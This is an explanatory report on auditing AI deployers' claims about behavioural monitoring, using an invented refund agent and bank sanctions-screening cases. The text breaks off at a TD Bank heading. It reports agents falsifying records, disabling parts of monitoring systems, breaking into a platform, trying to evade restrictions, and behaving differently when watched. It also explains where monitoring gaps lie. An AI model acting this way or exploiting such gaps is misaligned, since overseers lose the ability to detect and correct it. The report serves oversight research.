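# Can regulators verify behavioural monitoring claims made by AI deployers?

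## How AI behaviour is monitored in use and what deployers claim about it

Behavioural monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means recording what an AI system does while people use it and searching those records for signs of misbehaviour. It complements testing before release, when a developer tests the system under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains that such tests miss a good deal because the same request can produce different behaviour on different occasions, real users bring situations that no tester anticipated, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

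Monitoring matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and act through other software, for example by running code, sending email or moving money. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, and the organisation that develops and supplies it is its provider. One company can be both, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is when it uses its own agents for its engineering work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, which are AI models that check what agents do, as the main oversight of internally deployed agents.

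Deployers monitor their AI systems to protect themselves, to reassure customers and, in some cases, to comply with a law or directive. Many also say publicly that they monitor their systems continuously and catch what goes wrong. To verify such a claim, a regulator first has to know what the monitoring consists of.

### From session record to response

Pellworth, an invented online travel agency, uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up bookings, pay out up to £500 and write to customers. Pellworth's rules require it to check a customer's identity before it sends money to a new card. At 14:10 one day, the agent skips this check, refunds £400 to a new card, and writes in the customer's file that the check was successful.

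Pellworth's software stores a session record containing the customer's messages, the agent's replies, each action it took in other software and, where the provider makes it available, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Anything missing from the record cannot be seen at any later stage. Capturing everything is difficult. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues about trouble with logging across distributed infrastructure, where one task leaves traces on many machines, and about staff who asked AI services work questions through personal accounts, which leave the employer with no record.

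The deployer next selects which sessions to monitor. The monitor, the software that reads session records and flags suspicious behaviour, is often an AI model itself, and running it costs money. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI put the computing overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%. A deployer with a smaller budget may have the monitor read only a sample of sessions, or only those in which money moved. Privacy commitments can also prevent the monitor from reading some records. Pellworth's monitor reads nine sessions in ten; the rest run through an old telephone-booking system that isn't connected to the monitor.

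The monitor gives each record it reads a score, here from 0 to 100, for how suspicious the session looks. The refund session scores 83, above the threshold of 70 that Pellworth chose, so the monitor flags it. A lower threshold would catch more bad sessions but also give reviewers many more harmless ones to check.

Before a person sees a flag, Pellworth runs a second automated check that removes duplicates and familiar false alarms. Such filters save labour, but they can also discard a genuine case that the monitor caught. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out this weakness. The refund session passes the filter and waits overnight in a queue. At 09:40 a reviewer opens it, sees that the identity check never happened, and escalates it to a manager. The manager recovers the money, withdraws the agent's permission to pay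 new cards, and orders a search for other customers with the same problem.

A monitoring pipeline consists of capture, selection, scoring, filtering, review and response, though real pipelines can have more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its words. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A genuine case can be lost at any stage, so an outsider can infer little about the whole pipeline from a good figure for one stage.

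### What monitors look for, and when

According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. Deployers that serve the public also worry that users may misuse the system, for example to commit fraud, and that it may give harmful advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine.

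Detecting unauthorised actions, deception, misuse and harmful advice requires different evidence. To find an unauthorised action, a monitor compares what the agent did with what its permissions allow. To find deception, it compares what the agent wrote with what the agent did, as in the false note in Pellworth's file. Misuse often depends on the user's intentions, and Rao and colleagues cite the developers of one usage-analysis tool, who concede that they cannot definitively determine those intentions. Detecting harmful advice requires a human or machine reviewer with knowledge of the subject. A monitor may detect one of these behaviours well and another badly, but a deployer that claims to catch "harmful behaviour" is claiming to detect all four.

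Pellworth's monitor reads the session only after the money has gone. GovAI calls this offline monitoring, and AI companies use it for the agents they run internally. The alternative is real-time blocking, which checks each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. A blocking check would have kept the £400 in Pellworth's account, but it would also have delayed every other refund while it ran, and each false alarm would have stopped a payment to an honest customer. It would also have had less evidence to work with, because the agent wrote its false note only after paying.

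OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, and regulators should also treat them separately. Review after the fact can limit harm that builds up over time or that a firm can undo, but not harm that is immediate and irreversible, such as an agent publishing a confidential file.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that Pellworth's agent handles 100,000 sessions in a month, and that someone with perfect knowledge could sort them into bad and harmless.

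| Stage | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Monitor reads the record | 90 | 89,910 | 90,000 |
| Monitor flags it | 72 | 999 | 1,071 |
| Flag survives the filter and reaches a reviewer | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Reviewer escalates it | 54 | 6 | 60 |

Most of the vocabulary of monitoring can be read off these counts:

- The **base rate** is how common bad behaviour is among all sessions: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
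- **Coverage** is the share of all sessions that the monitor actually reads: 90%.
- **Recall** is the share of truly bad sessions that the monitor flags: 72 of 100, or 72%. The ten that it never read count as misses.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless sessions that it flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
- The **end-to-end detection rate** is the share of truly bad sessions that a human reviewer ends up escalating: 54%.

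Another measure is detection lag, the time between a bad action and its discovery by a person who can respond. For the £400 refund, the lag was nineteen and a half hours, from 14:10 to 09:40 the next day. The monitor may have flagged the session within minutes, but the lag includes the night the session spent in the queue.

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one flag in fifteen is genuine, because bad sessions are so rare that harmless ones make up 999 of the 1,071 flags. If the rate rose to 2%, Pellworth would have another 999 harmless sessions to deal with each month. The number of false flags is the main reason deployers put filters between the monitor and the reviewers, and hesitate to lower the threshold.

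Pellworth does not have the figures in the first two columns. It knows the totals and, after investigation, that 54 of its 60 escalated cases were real, but it does not know that there were 100 bad sessions to find. Rao and colleagues report the same problem across the field, where reliable labels for what a deployed system did are often late, expensive or missing.

### Why a quiet monitor is ambiguous

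The missing columns make it hard to interpret any count of incidents. The number of real cases that a firm finds, C, is the product of three quantities:

C = N × b × d

Here N is the number of sessions, b the base rate and d the end-to-end detection rate. For Pellworth, 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.54 gives 54, but so does 100,000 × 0.0054 × 0.10. The firm would therefore confirm 54 cases if its agent misbehaved 100 times a month and the pipeline detected 54% of them, or if the agent misbehaved 540 times and the pipeline detected 10%. If the count fell to 27 next month, Pellworth could not tell from the count alone whether the agent had improved or the pipeline's detection rate had halved.

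A monitor can miss misbehaviour for ordinary reasons. An engineer changes a data format and records stop arriving, a manager raises the threshold to clear a backlog, or tired reviewers close cases too fast. The monitored system can also cause the failure. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had disabled parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, Semafor). A disabled part of a monitor raises no alerts, which looks like good behaviour on a dashboard. Rao and colleagues at NIST found a subtler concern, both in the literature and among practitioners, that a system may behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it does not.

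A high incident count is also ambiguous, because a deployer that improves its monitor will find more incidents and may look worse than a competitor that barely monitors. A regulator that ranked firms by how few incidents they report would reward poor monitoring.

### The state of practice

There is no accepted standard yet for how deployers should monitor AI behaviour in use. The best evidence for this is a report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. Staff also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the material from the workshops and papers by theme.

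One classification divides the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers the system's dealings with people, security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring covers laws and rules. The sixth category covers large-scale effects on society. Behavioural monitoring has no category of its own. Deception falls under security, breaches of the terms of service under compliance, and poor advice under functionality or human factors. Because "monitoring" covers so much, a firm could truthfully state that it monitors its AI system when it only checks whether the servers are running.

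The term "continuous" is also poorly defined. The NIST definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement, "potentially" a continuous one, and one workshop attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against" and of having no clear plan for responding to anomalies. One asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent".

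This is a survey of opinion, so it can show which problems practitioners recognise but not how often each occurs. NIST staff worked from notes rather than recordings, two of the workshops were by invitation only, and the literature review stopped in June 2025, before developers published most of what is now known about monitoring their own agents. Later work gives no sign that the methods have settled. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recast the six categories as types of audit and still found that safety lacks a definition precise enough to audit against. In December 2026 AISI described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

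### What deployers claim

Public claims about monitoring range from precise figures to a single adjective. In 2026, OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how it monitors the agents that write code inside the company. It said it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers or users intend. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. More serious cases go to human review within 30 minutes. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups, was not monitored, and OpenAI said it was working to close that gap.

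The company also reported that some agents had tried to upload files to the public internet and some had tried to get around restrictions. It said it had not yet detected any real case of sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Few companies have disclosed as much. Still, the figures measure coverage and speed, and none measures recall, the share of actual incidents that monitoring detects. The absence of detected sabotage could therefore mean that none occurred or that the monitor missed it. GovAI judges the published information too thin for outsiders to assess overall effectiveness. The 30-minute limit applies only to sending a case to review, so a person may not have read it by then.

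The 99.9% figure also covers only coding traffic, and agents do other work. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated roughly 75% to 94% for internal agentic traffic after a summer exercise inside OpenAI. Both figures can be right, since they describe different traffic and METR assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. In its safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI then dropped the percentage and wrote of "universal monitoring of full trajectories", where a trajectory is the complete course of an agent's session.

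Suppose that Pellworth's website tells customers that the firm "continuously monitors its AI agent and catches harmful behaviour". Its monitor skips one session in ten, nobody escalates 46 of every 100 bad sessions, and a stolen refund can sit in a queue overnight. Pellworth's lawyers could still defend every word of the claim, because the monitor runs day and night and catches harmful behaviour 54 times a month.

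## Turning a monitoring claim into statements that can be tested

Pellworth's lawyers can defend its claim because almost nothing could contradict it. The firm has never listed what counts as "harmful behaviour", and the word "catches" would be accurate even if its monitoring caught only a handful of cases a year. An auditor who wants to test such a claim first rewrites it as statements that specific findings would refute, and asks the deployer to accept them before testing starts. Otherwise the deployer can wait for the results and choose whichever interpretation of the claim fits them.

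Suppose Pellworth has grown. Its agent now handles bookings and changes as well as refunds, across 10 million sessions a year. Engineers have connected most of the old telephone system to the monitor, so the earlier monthly figures no longer apply. Pellworth now claims on its website that it monitors every session and catches 95% of serious misconduct.

The new claim includes numbers but no time period or definition of serious misconduct. "Catches" could also mean either that the monitor flags a session or that a person escalates it. The auditor and the firm agree to use the calendar year and to cover three types of misconduct: unauthorised payments, false entries in customers' files, and disclosure of one customer's data to another. They also agree to count a case as caught only when a reviewer escalates it, because a flag doesn't protect customers unless someone acts on it.

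### From one claim to six statements

| Subject | Statement for the calendar year | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor read all 10 million sessions | Any session without a monitor score |
| Recall | The monitor flagged at least 99% of bad sessions of each type | A flag rate clearly below 99% for planted cases of any one type |
| Survival | At least 98% of correctly flagged sessions passed the filter | The filter discards clearly more than 2% of flagged planted cases |
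| Reviewer escalation | Reviewers escalated at least 98% of the bad sessions they saw | Reviewers close clearly more than 2% of the planted cases they see |
| Detection lag | A reviewer opened 95% of escalated cases within four hours of the bad action | More than 5% took longer |
| Response | Within a day of every escalation, staff stopped the harm and searched for similar sessions | One escalated case in which staff did not do both |

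"Clearly" here means by more than chance could explain. The percentages for recall, survival and escalation follow from the firm's claim to catch 95% of cases. With full coverage, 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 comes to 0.95, so the firm can lose only one or two cases in a hundred at each stage.

Companies often state coverage loosely, although it looks like the easiest of the six to state. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%. OpenAI gave a far more precise figure for coding traffic, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning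 did not run on those evaluations.

A coverage statement therefore needs a separate figure for each monitor and each kind of use. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model describes one monitor that reads every output from the most common agent set-ups but only 5% of outputs from certain others. A second monitor, which also receives the prompts, reads a 25% sample of the actions in those common set-ups. Whether a session counts as "monitored" depends on which monitor the claim refers to and how much of the session that monitor has to read.

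Recall needs a separate figure for each type of behaviour because an average can hide poor performance on one type. A monitor that flagged 99 of 100 unauthorised payments, 99 of 100 data disclosures and 72 of 100 false entries would have an overall recall of 90%, and Pellworth's customers would not learn from that figure that the monitor had missed more than a quarter of the false entries.

The detection rate also depends on the difficulty of the test cases. In the same Anthropic report, one monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts containing dangerous or scheming behaviour, 87% of a hard benchmark, and close to 0% of attacks that used a METR tester's best strategy. A company could quote any of these as its detection rate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers use a shared set of threat types, so that outsiders can compare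 developers, and disclose how the tested set-up differs from the one in production. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which access to the agent's written reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. If a firm tested its monitor with that reasoning but ran it without, its published figure would be far above the monitor's real performance.

Survival and reviewer escalation receive much less attention than flagging, although most of the sorting happens after a transcript is flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Discarding the rest may be right if nearly all the flags are false alarms, but only a test with known bad cases can establish whether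 the genuine ones are among the 50. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at any company.

They also divide the time from an agent's action to its mitigation into three lags: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to mitigation. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A deployer with that record could meet a strict promise on detection lag and still leave an agent running for hours, so response needs its own deadline.

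### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for any of the six statements can come in four grades. It can show that a policy exists, that the control's design is sound, that the control operated throughout the period, or that the control catches what it should.

A policy takes the least work to produce. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for instance, advises government bodies to monitor whether an agent stays within its permitted scope and to watch for unexpected patterns of behaviour. The advice is sensible, but it describes activities without setting a result they must achieve. A department could copy it into a manual and truthfully report that it has a monitoring policy without having a working monitor.

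To judge the design, an auditor asks whether the pipeline would catch misconduct if the software and staff did everything the documents describe. At Pellworth, the auditor would read the monitor's instructions, the threshold and the filter's rules, and follow one session from capture to response. The auditor might find that the filter discards any flag resembling an earlier false alarm, and that fraudulent refunds closely resemble honest ones. This design could miss fraud even if every component worked as documented.

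Auditors have long distinguished the design of controls from their operation, most visibly in reports on service organisations, which are firms such as payroll processors whose work other companies' accounts depend on. Since each client's auditor cannot inspect the processor separately, one auditor examines it and reports to all of them. The international standard for these reports, ISAE 3402, has two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the organisation describes its controls fairly and has designed them suitably, as at a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, and lists the tests performed and their results. The American SOC 2 reports that many software suppliers give their customers come in the same two types.

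Under ISAE 3402, an auditor testing whether a control operated cannot rely on asking staff alone, and has to establish how the organisation applied the control, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. Good results from last year do not justify less testing this year. For a monitor, that would mean examining days from across the year, including weekends, days when the software was updated, and the weeks when the queue was longest.

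An incident at Anthropic illustrates why auditors need evidence that a monitoring system is operating, as well as evidence of its design. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had filters to block dangerous biological content, but a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging for chats with contractors, so nothing reached a reviewer. An auditor who examined only the filters' design could have approved them and missed the failure, which a search for their output in the contractor traffic would have revealed.

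Even proof that a monitor operated as described may not show how well it detects misconduct. If a payroll control requires two managers to sign every large payment, an auditor who finds both signatures has learned most of what matters, but a monitor can read every session all year and still misjudge a third of the bad ones. Whether a Type 2 report would expose this depends on the objective that the organisation set for the control. If Pellworth's objective were "the monitor scores every session", an auditor could confirm it without testing any of the monitor's judgements. If it were "reviewers escalate 95% of serious misconduct", the auditor would need evidence of detection, usually from planted cases. Regulators should therefore check the objective before reading the auditor's opinion.

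A deployer can also have different grades of evidence for different statements. Pellworth might have test results for recall, a year of timestamps for detection lag, and only a written procedure for response. If an auditor gave one overall grade, it would hide how weak the evidence for response is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by Jørgensen and Homewood (GovAI, 2026), is the most direct study of whether public evidence supports such statements. They looked at how AI companies assess the monitoring of their own agents and found published information from only two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies test whether the monitor flags synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. Neither company's published results include an end-to-end detection rate.

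OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. The monitor's recall could still be low, because employees may notice only the most obvious misbehaviour. Suppose that agents misbehave in 100 sessions and staff report the ten most blatant. A monitor that catches only those ten would match every staff report but have a recall of 10%. The comparison would give a fair estimate of recall only if staff were as likely to notice subtle cases as blatant ones. It is more useful for refuting a claim, because a monitor that missed cases staff had spotted would be inadequate.

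Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks. According to GovAI, it did not report how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. The Mythos Preview report describes one small test of this, in which Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic and the filtering stage behind one monitor surfaced four of them. Five cases are too few to show how reliable the filter is, because a filter that lost half of all genuine cases would still surface at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter behind its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

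Some incidents are lost at this stage. The company describes two in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither got through the pipeline, probably because the filter focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that Google DeepMind has since begun publishing detection results too. These results come from benchmarks, a version of an internal codebase, and honeypots, which are situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

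To let outsiders judge the whole pipeline, GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the fraction of those reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

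Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of the end-to-end rate, and the fifth recommendation determines how much to trust that estimate. The list combines flagging and filtering into one number, which is enough to judge the result but not to identify which step is at fault when the number is poor. The list also covers only detection, so a company could follow all five recommendations without revealing whether anybody stopped the agent.

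### Pellworth's end-to-end rate

The auditor now tests Pellworth by planting 300 cases of serious misconduct among the sessions the monitor reads and following each one through the pipeline.

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share of previous stage | Share of all 300 | Agreed minimum for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 300 | | 100% | |
| Monitor flags the case | 270 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Flag survives the filter and reaches a reviewer | 230 | 85% | 77% | 98% |
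| Reviewer escalates it | 184 | 80% | 61% | 98% |

The auditor also finds that the monitor processed 97% of the year's sessions. It missed the other 300,000 because they came through a part of the telephone system that engineers had not yet connected. The end-to-end detection rate is therefore about 0.97 × 0.61, or 59%.

Pellworth's claim fails on any reading. Even if "catches" meant only that the monitor flags a session, the monitor would have caught 90% of the 300 planted cases, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the agreed reading, reviewers escalate 59 of every 100 sessions with serious misconduct. Of the other 41, the monitor leaves about 3 unread and fails to flag 10, the filter discards 13, and reviewers wrongly close 15.

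More than two-thirds of the losses occur after the monitoring stage. With nothing else changed, a perfect monitor would raise the end-to-end rate from 59% to about 66%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to about 74%. A firm that published only its monitor's flag rate would direct attention, and probably money, to the monitor when improving review could help more.

### When multiplying the stages misleads

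The forecast of 66% assumes that the 30 cases the monitor missed would fare as well in the later stages as the 270 it flagged. They probably would not, since whatever hid them from the monitor may also hide them from a reviewer. The figure of 184 out of 300 doesn't depend on this assumption, because the auditor followed the same cases from start to finish. An overall figure is less reliable when a firm tests each stage on a separate batch of cases and multiplies the results.

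Suppose 100 bad sessions include 60 blatant and 40 subtle ones. The monitor flags all the blatant sessions and half the subtle ones, 80 in total. Reviewers, tested separately on a fresh batch with the same mix, also escalate all the blatant sessions and half the subtle ones, or 80%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 64% for the whole pipeline. In the real pipeline, reviewers see the 60 blatant sessions and only 20 subtle ones, and they escalate 60 plus 10, or 70% of the original 100. The estimate is too low because the monitor has already removed many of the sessions that reviewers would have missed. The pipeline catches only 10 of the 40 subtle sessions, and this 25% rate matters more than the 70% average if the concern is an agent that conceals what it does.

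With backup monitors, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose Pellworth buys a second monitor that reads the same sessions, and counts a session as caught if either monitor flags it. If each misses 20% of bad sessions, multiplying the miss rates suggests that only 4% get past both. But if both miss the same subtle cases, 20% still get past, and the second monitor adds nothing. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. Two monitors built on similar models could also share blind spots.

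Multiplying by the 97% coverage figure is correct only if serious misconduct is as common in the sessions the monitor skips as in those it reads. If misconduct were about eight times as common in the unread sessions on Pellworth's telephone line, where callers cannot upload identity documents, that 3% of sessions would contain about 20% of the misconduct. The end-to-end rate would be 0.80 × 0.61, or 49%.

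There is good reason to expect gaps of this kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes AI laboratories where the little unmonitored traffic comes mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, to which standard controls are least likely to apply. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, but treats them as more like a fixed reduction in recall than a weakness the model would exploit. This is partly because its models did not name these gaps when asked to guess the monitoring's main weaknesses. That is some evidence that those models would not deliberately exploit the gaps, but it has no bearing on the simpler possibility that unusual set-ups produce more misbehaviour without any intent to hide it.

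Pellworth's auditor should therefore report 59% as an estimate that depends on an assumption about the telephone line, and say what the rate would be if the assumption were wrong. If Pellworth kept the records, reviewers could replace the assumption with evidence by reading a random sample of the 300,000 unread sessions.

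## What regulators learned from testing fraud and sanctions detectors

Bank supervisors have been checking claims like Pellworth's for well over a decade. Banks must look for signs of money laundering in customers' payments and may not do business with people or companies under sanctions. A large bank handles too many payments for staff to read, so it uses software to raise alerts and analysts to review them, much as Pellworth does with its agent's sessions. Supervisors have learned a good deal about how these detectors fail and how long a bank can run a failing one before anyone makes it stop.

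### How the detectors work

Transaction monitoring looks for patterns typical of laundering, usually after the payments have gone through. *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charges against the parent of the tenth-largest American bank, describes the usual steps. Software checks transactions against a series of rules, which banks call scenarios, and raises an alert when a transaction or group of transactions meets a rule's conditions. One rule might cover deposits of more than $10,000 within five days. An analyst then decides whether the activity is suspicious enough to investigate further or to report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Many fraud detectors instead use a statistical model to score each payment, and the bank holds or reviews any payment that scores above a threshold.

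Sanctions screening compares the names of customers, and of the people they pay, with an official list. An exact comparison would miss a listed person whose name a clerk had misspelled or transliterated differently from Russian or Arabic. The software therefore scores how closely two names match and raises an alert when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. An analyst then checks whether the person is the one on the list or has a similar name.

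### What New York requires

New York's Department of Financial Services has applied a regulation called Part 504 since 2017. Its central section, reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, requires banks to test both their transaction monitoring and their sanctions screening from end to end, before and after putting them into use. For transaction monitoring, the test covers, where relevant, governance, data mapping, the codes that label each type of transaction, the logic of the rules, validation of any models, and the input data and results.

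Data mapping means tracing each piece of information from the system that first records it to the place where the detector reads it. If a payment system recorded a country as a two-letter code and the detector expected three letters, no rule about that country would raise an alert, and no error message would appear. The regulation also requires banks to identify every source of relevant data and to check that the data arrive complete and accurate. An auditor could run a similar check on Pellworth by listing every channel through which customers reach the agent and comparing the number of sessions in each with the number the monitor scored.

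Testing a detector before launch can reveal faults in its design, but a detector can also stop working later without anyone changing it, for example when the bank introduces a product whose transaction code no rule recognises. Part 504 therefore requires banks to keep analysing whether their rules and thresholds still make sense. A bank that finds a serious weakness must document its plan to fix it and keep the documents ready for inspection.

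Each year, by 15 April, the bank's board or a senior officer must also certify to the regulator that the programme complies. This gives a named person a reason to ask for the test results before signing. But the certificate is only a claim, made to the best of the signatory's knowledge, so it would be of little use without the duty to test. If a regulator required AI deployers to certify compliance but not to test their monitors, signatories would never have to find out whether the monitors worked.

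### Sampling below the threshold

Even with a complete data feed and sound rules, monitoring software can miss real cases that score slightly too low to raise an alert. To estimate how many, testers have analysts investigate a random sample of activity from just below the alert threshold as if the software had flagged it. If more than a few of the sampled cases are suspicious, the bank should consider lowering the threshold.

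Pellworth's monitor flags sessions that score above 70. Suppose 40,000 of the year's sessions scored between 60 and 70, and reviewers read a random sample of 500 and found serious misconduct in five. That 1% rate suggests about 400 missed cases in the whole band. With only five cases found, the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 930. Even the lower figure would mean Pellworth was missing real cases near the threshold, and reading 500 sessions is a small job for a firm of its size.

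Below-threshold sampling is a good check on where a firm has set its threshold because it finds near misses. It is a poor check on whether the monitor can recognise misconduct, since it is unlikely to find cases that the monitor scored as innocent. Roughly 9.5 million of Pellworth's sessions scored below 60. If one in 20,000 of them contained serious misconduct, that would add 475 missed cases, more than in the band just under the threshold, but a random sample of 500 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including even one. An agent that hides its misconduct well enough would produce these low-scoring cases.

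### The FCA's screening tests

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, tested firms' detectors itself. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (May 2026) covers assessments of more than 150 firms since February 2022. As part of this work, FCA staff tested how firms had configured their screening software, using names from the UK Sanctions List both exactly as listed and with small changes, such as slightly different spellings.

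In testing, 90% of the alerts raised for exact name matches correctly identified the sanctioned party, compared with 75% for altered names. Both figures improved during the programme, perhaps because firms fixed the faults that testers found or because firms tested later were better prepared.

As the FCA words them, these figures are shares of the alerts raised, not recall, which is the share of all the test names that the software identified. Suppose testers enter 1,000 sanctioned names, the software raises alerts on 800, and 720 of those alerts point to the right person. Then 90% of the alerts are correct, but the software has identified only 72% of the names. The FCA did not publish how many names raised no alert. Some certainly raised none, because it describes systems in which long names exceeded a character limit and failed without warning. Recall may therefore have been lower than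 90% and 75%. Anyone who sets a similar test for AI monitors should publish the number of planted cases as well as alerts.

The causes of failure are at least as useful to know as the percentages. Most had little to do with how sophisticated the matching software was, and most have an obvious counterpart in monitoring AI agents.

| Where the fault lay | What the FCA found | A similar fault in an AI monitor |
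|---|---|---|
| Capture | A data feed failed at a wholesale bank, which left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period | Session records stop reaching the monitor |
| Reference data | Lists from outside vendors contained errors and omissions | The monitor works from an old list of the agent's permissions |
| Exclusions | Some systems skipped one-word names and names with digits by default | A default setting leaves out one kind of session |
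| Input limits | Long names failed without raising an alert | The monitor cannot read very long sessions in full |
| Matching | A retail bank's phonetic and spelling rules missed variants of a sanctioned person's name | The monitor misses a known type of misconduct in an unfamiliar form |
| Availability | A retail bank's outside screening system went down, and thousands of payments queued unscreened | The monitor's supplier has an outage |

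Some firms' software also removed honorifics from names inconsistently, and in some systems an honorific lowered the match score until it fell below the threshold. Some firms could not show that anyone senior had recently reviewed a decision to exclude part of the sanctions list. In several cases a firm had to ask its vendor why a name had raised no alert, because nobody at the firm understood the software well enough to explain it. A deployer that buys its monitor from an AI provider could easily end up in the same position, so a regulator should ask the deployer's own staff to explain a miss before asking the supplier.

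Firms' accounts of their own diligence would not have revealed much of this. In the FCA's proactive work, 76% of firms screened names daily, and about two-thirds said they loaded changes to the sanctions list within a day. A firm could do both and still miss every name its software excluded by default. Deficient screening and poor handling of alerts were the most common causes of the breaches that firms reported. Firms were also slow to find and report breaches. Of those reported in 2025, 35% concerned activity from earlier years, and firms took an average of 116 days to report a possible breach after identifying it.

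### What it means when a detector finds nothing

Of the firms that screened their customers repeatedly, 95% had found no true matches since 2022. For screened payments, the figure was 98%. Most British firms probably have no sanctioned customers, so a good detector and a bad one would usually both find no true matches.

If a firm has on average λ sanctioned customers and its screening finds a share d of them, the chance that it finds none is about e^(−λd). If all firms are alike, a 95% chance of finding none means that λd is about 0.05. That would be true if one firm in 18 had a sanctioned customer and screening found 90% of them, or if there were one sanctioned customer for every two firms and screening found only 10%. As with Pellworth's incident count, a regulator cannot tell from the 95% figure alone which is the case.

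A report of no cases is more informative when there is good reason to expect some. Suppose a large international bank should have about 20 sanctioned customers. Screening that catches 90% of such customers would almost never miss all of them, while screening that catches 10% would do so about one time in seven. A regulator could use the same reasoning on AI deployers. Finding no incidents in 1,000 sessions may mean nothing, but finding none in 10 million would be grounds for testing the monitoring if similar firms have caught the same agent misbehaving.

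A faulty detector can go unnoticed for years. In January 2023 Starling, a British online bank, discovered that since 2017 its automated system had screened customers against only a fraction of the full list of people under financial sanctions. The FCA fined it almost £29 million in October 2024 for this and other failings in its financial crime controls. A partial list produces fewer alerts, which a bank could easily mistake for a sign that none of its customers are under sanctions.

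An outsider could have found the fault in an afternoon by comparing the number of names in Starling's system with the number on the official list. Entering listed names at random would also have revealed it. If a system holds half the list and matches perfectly, ten random names would all raise alerts only about once in 1,000 tests. Smaller gaps need larger tests. If the system holds 90% of the list, ten names would all raise alerts about a third of the time, but 50 names would do so only about once in 200 tests.

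### TD Bank

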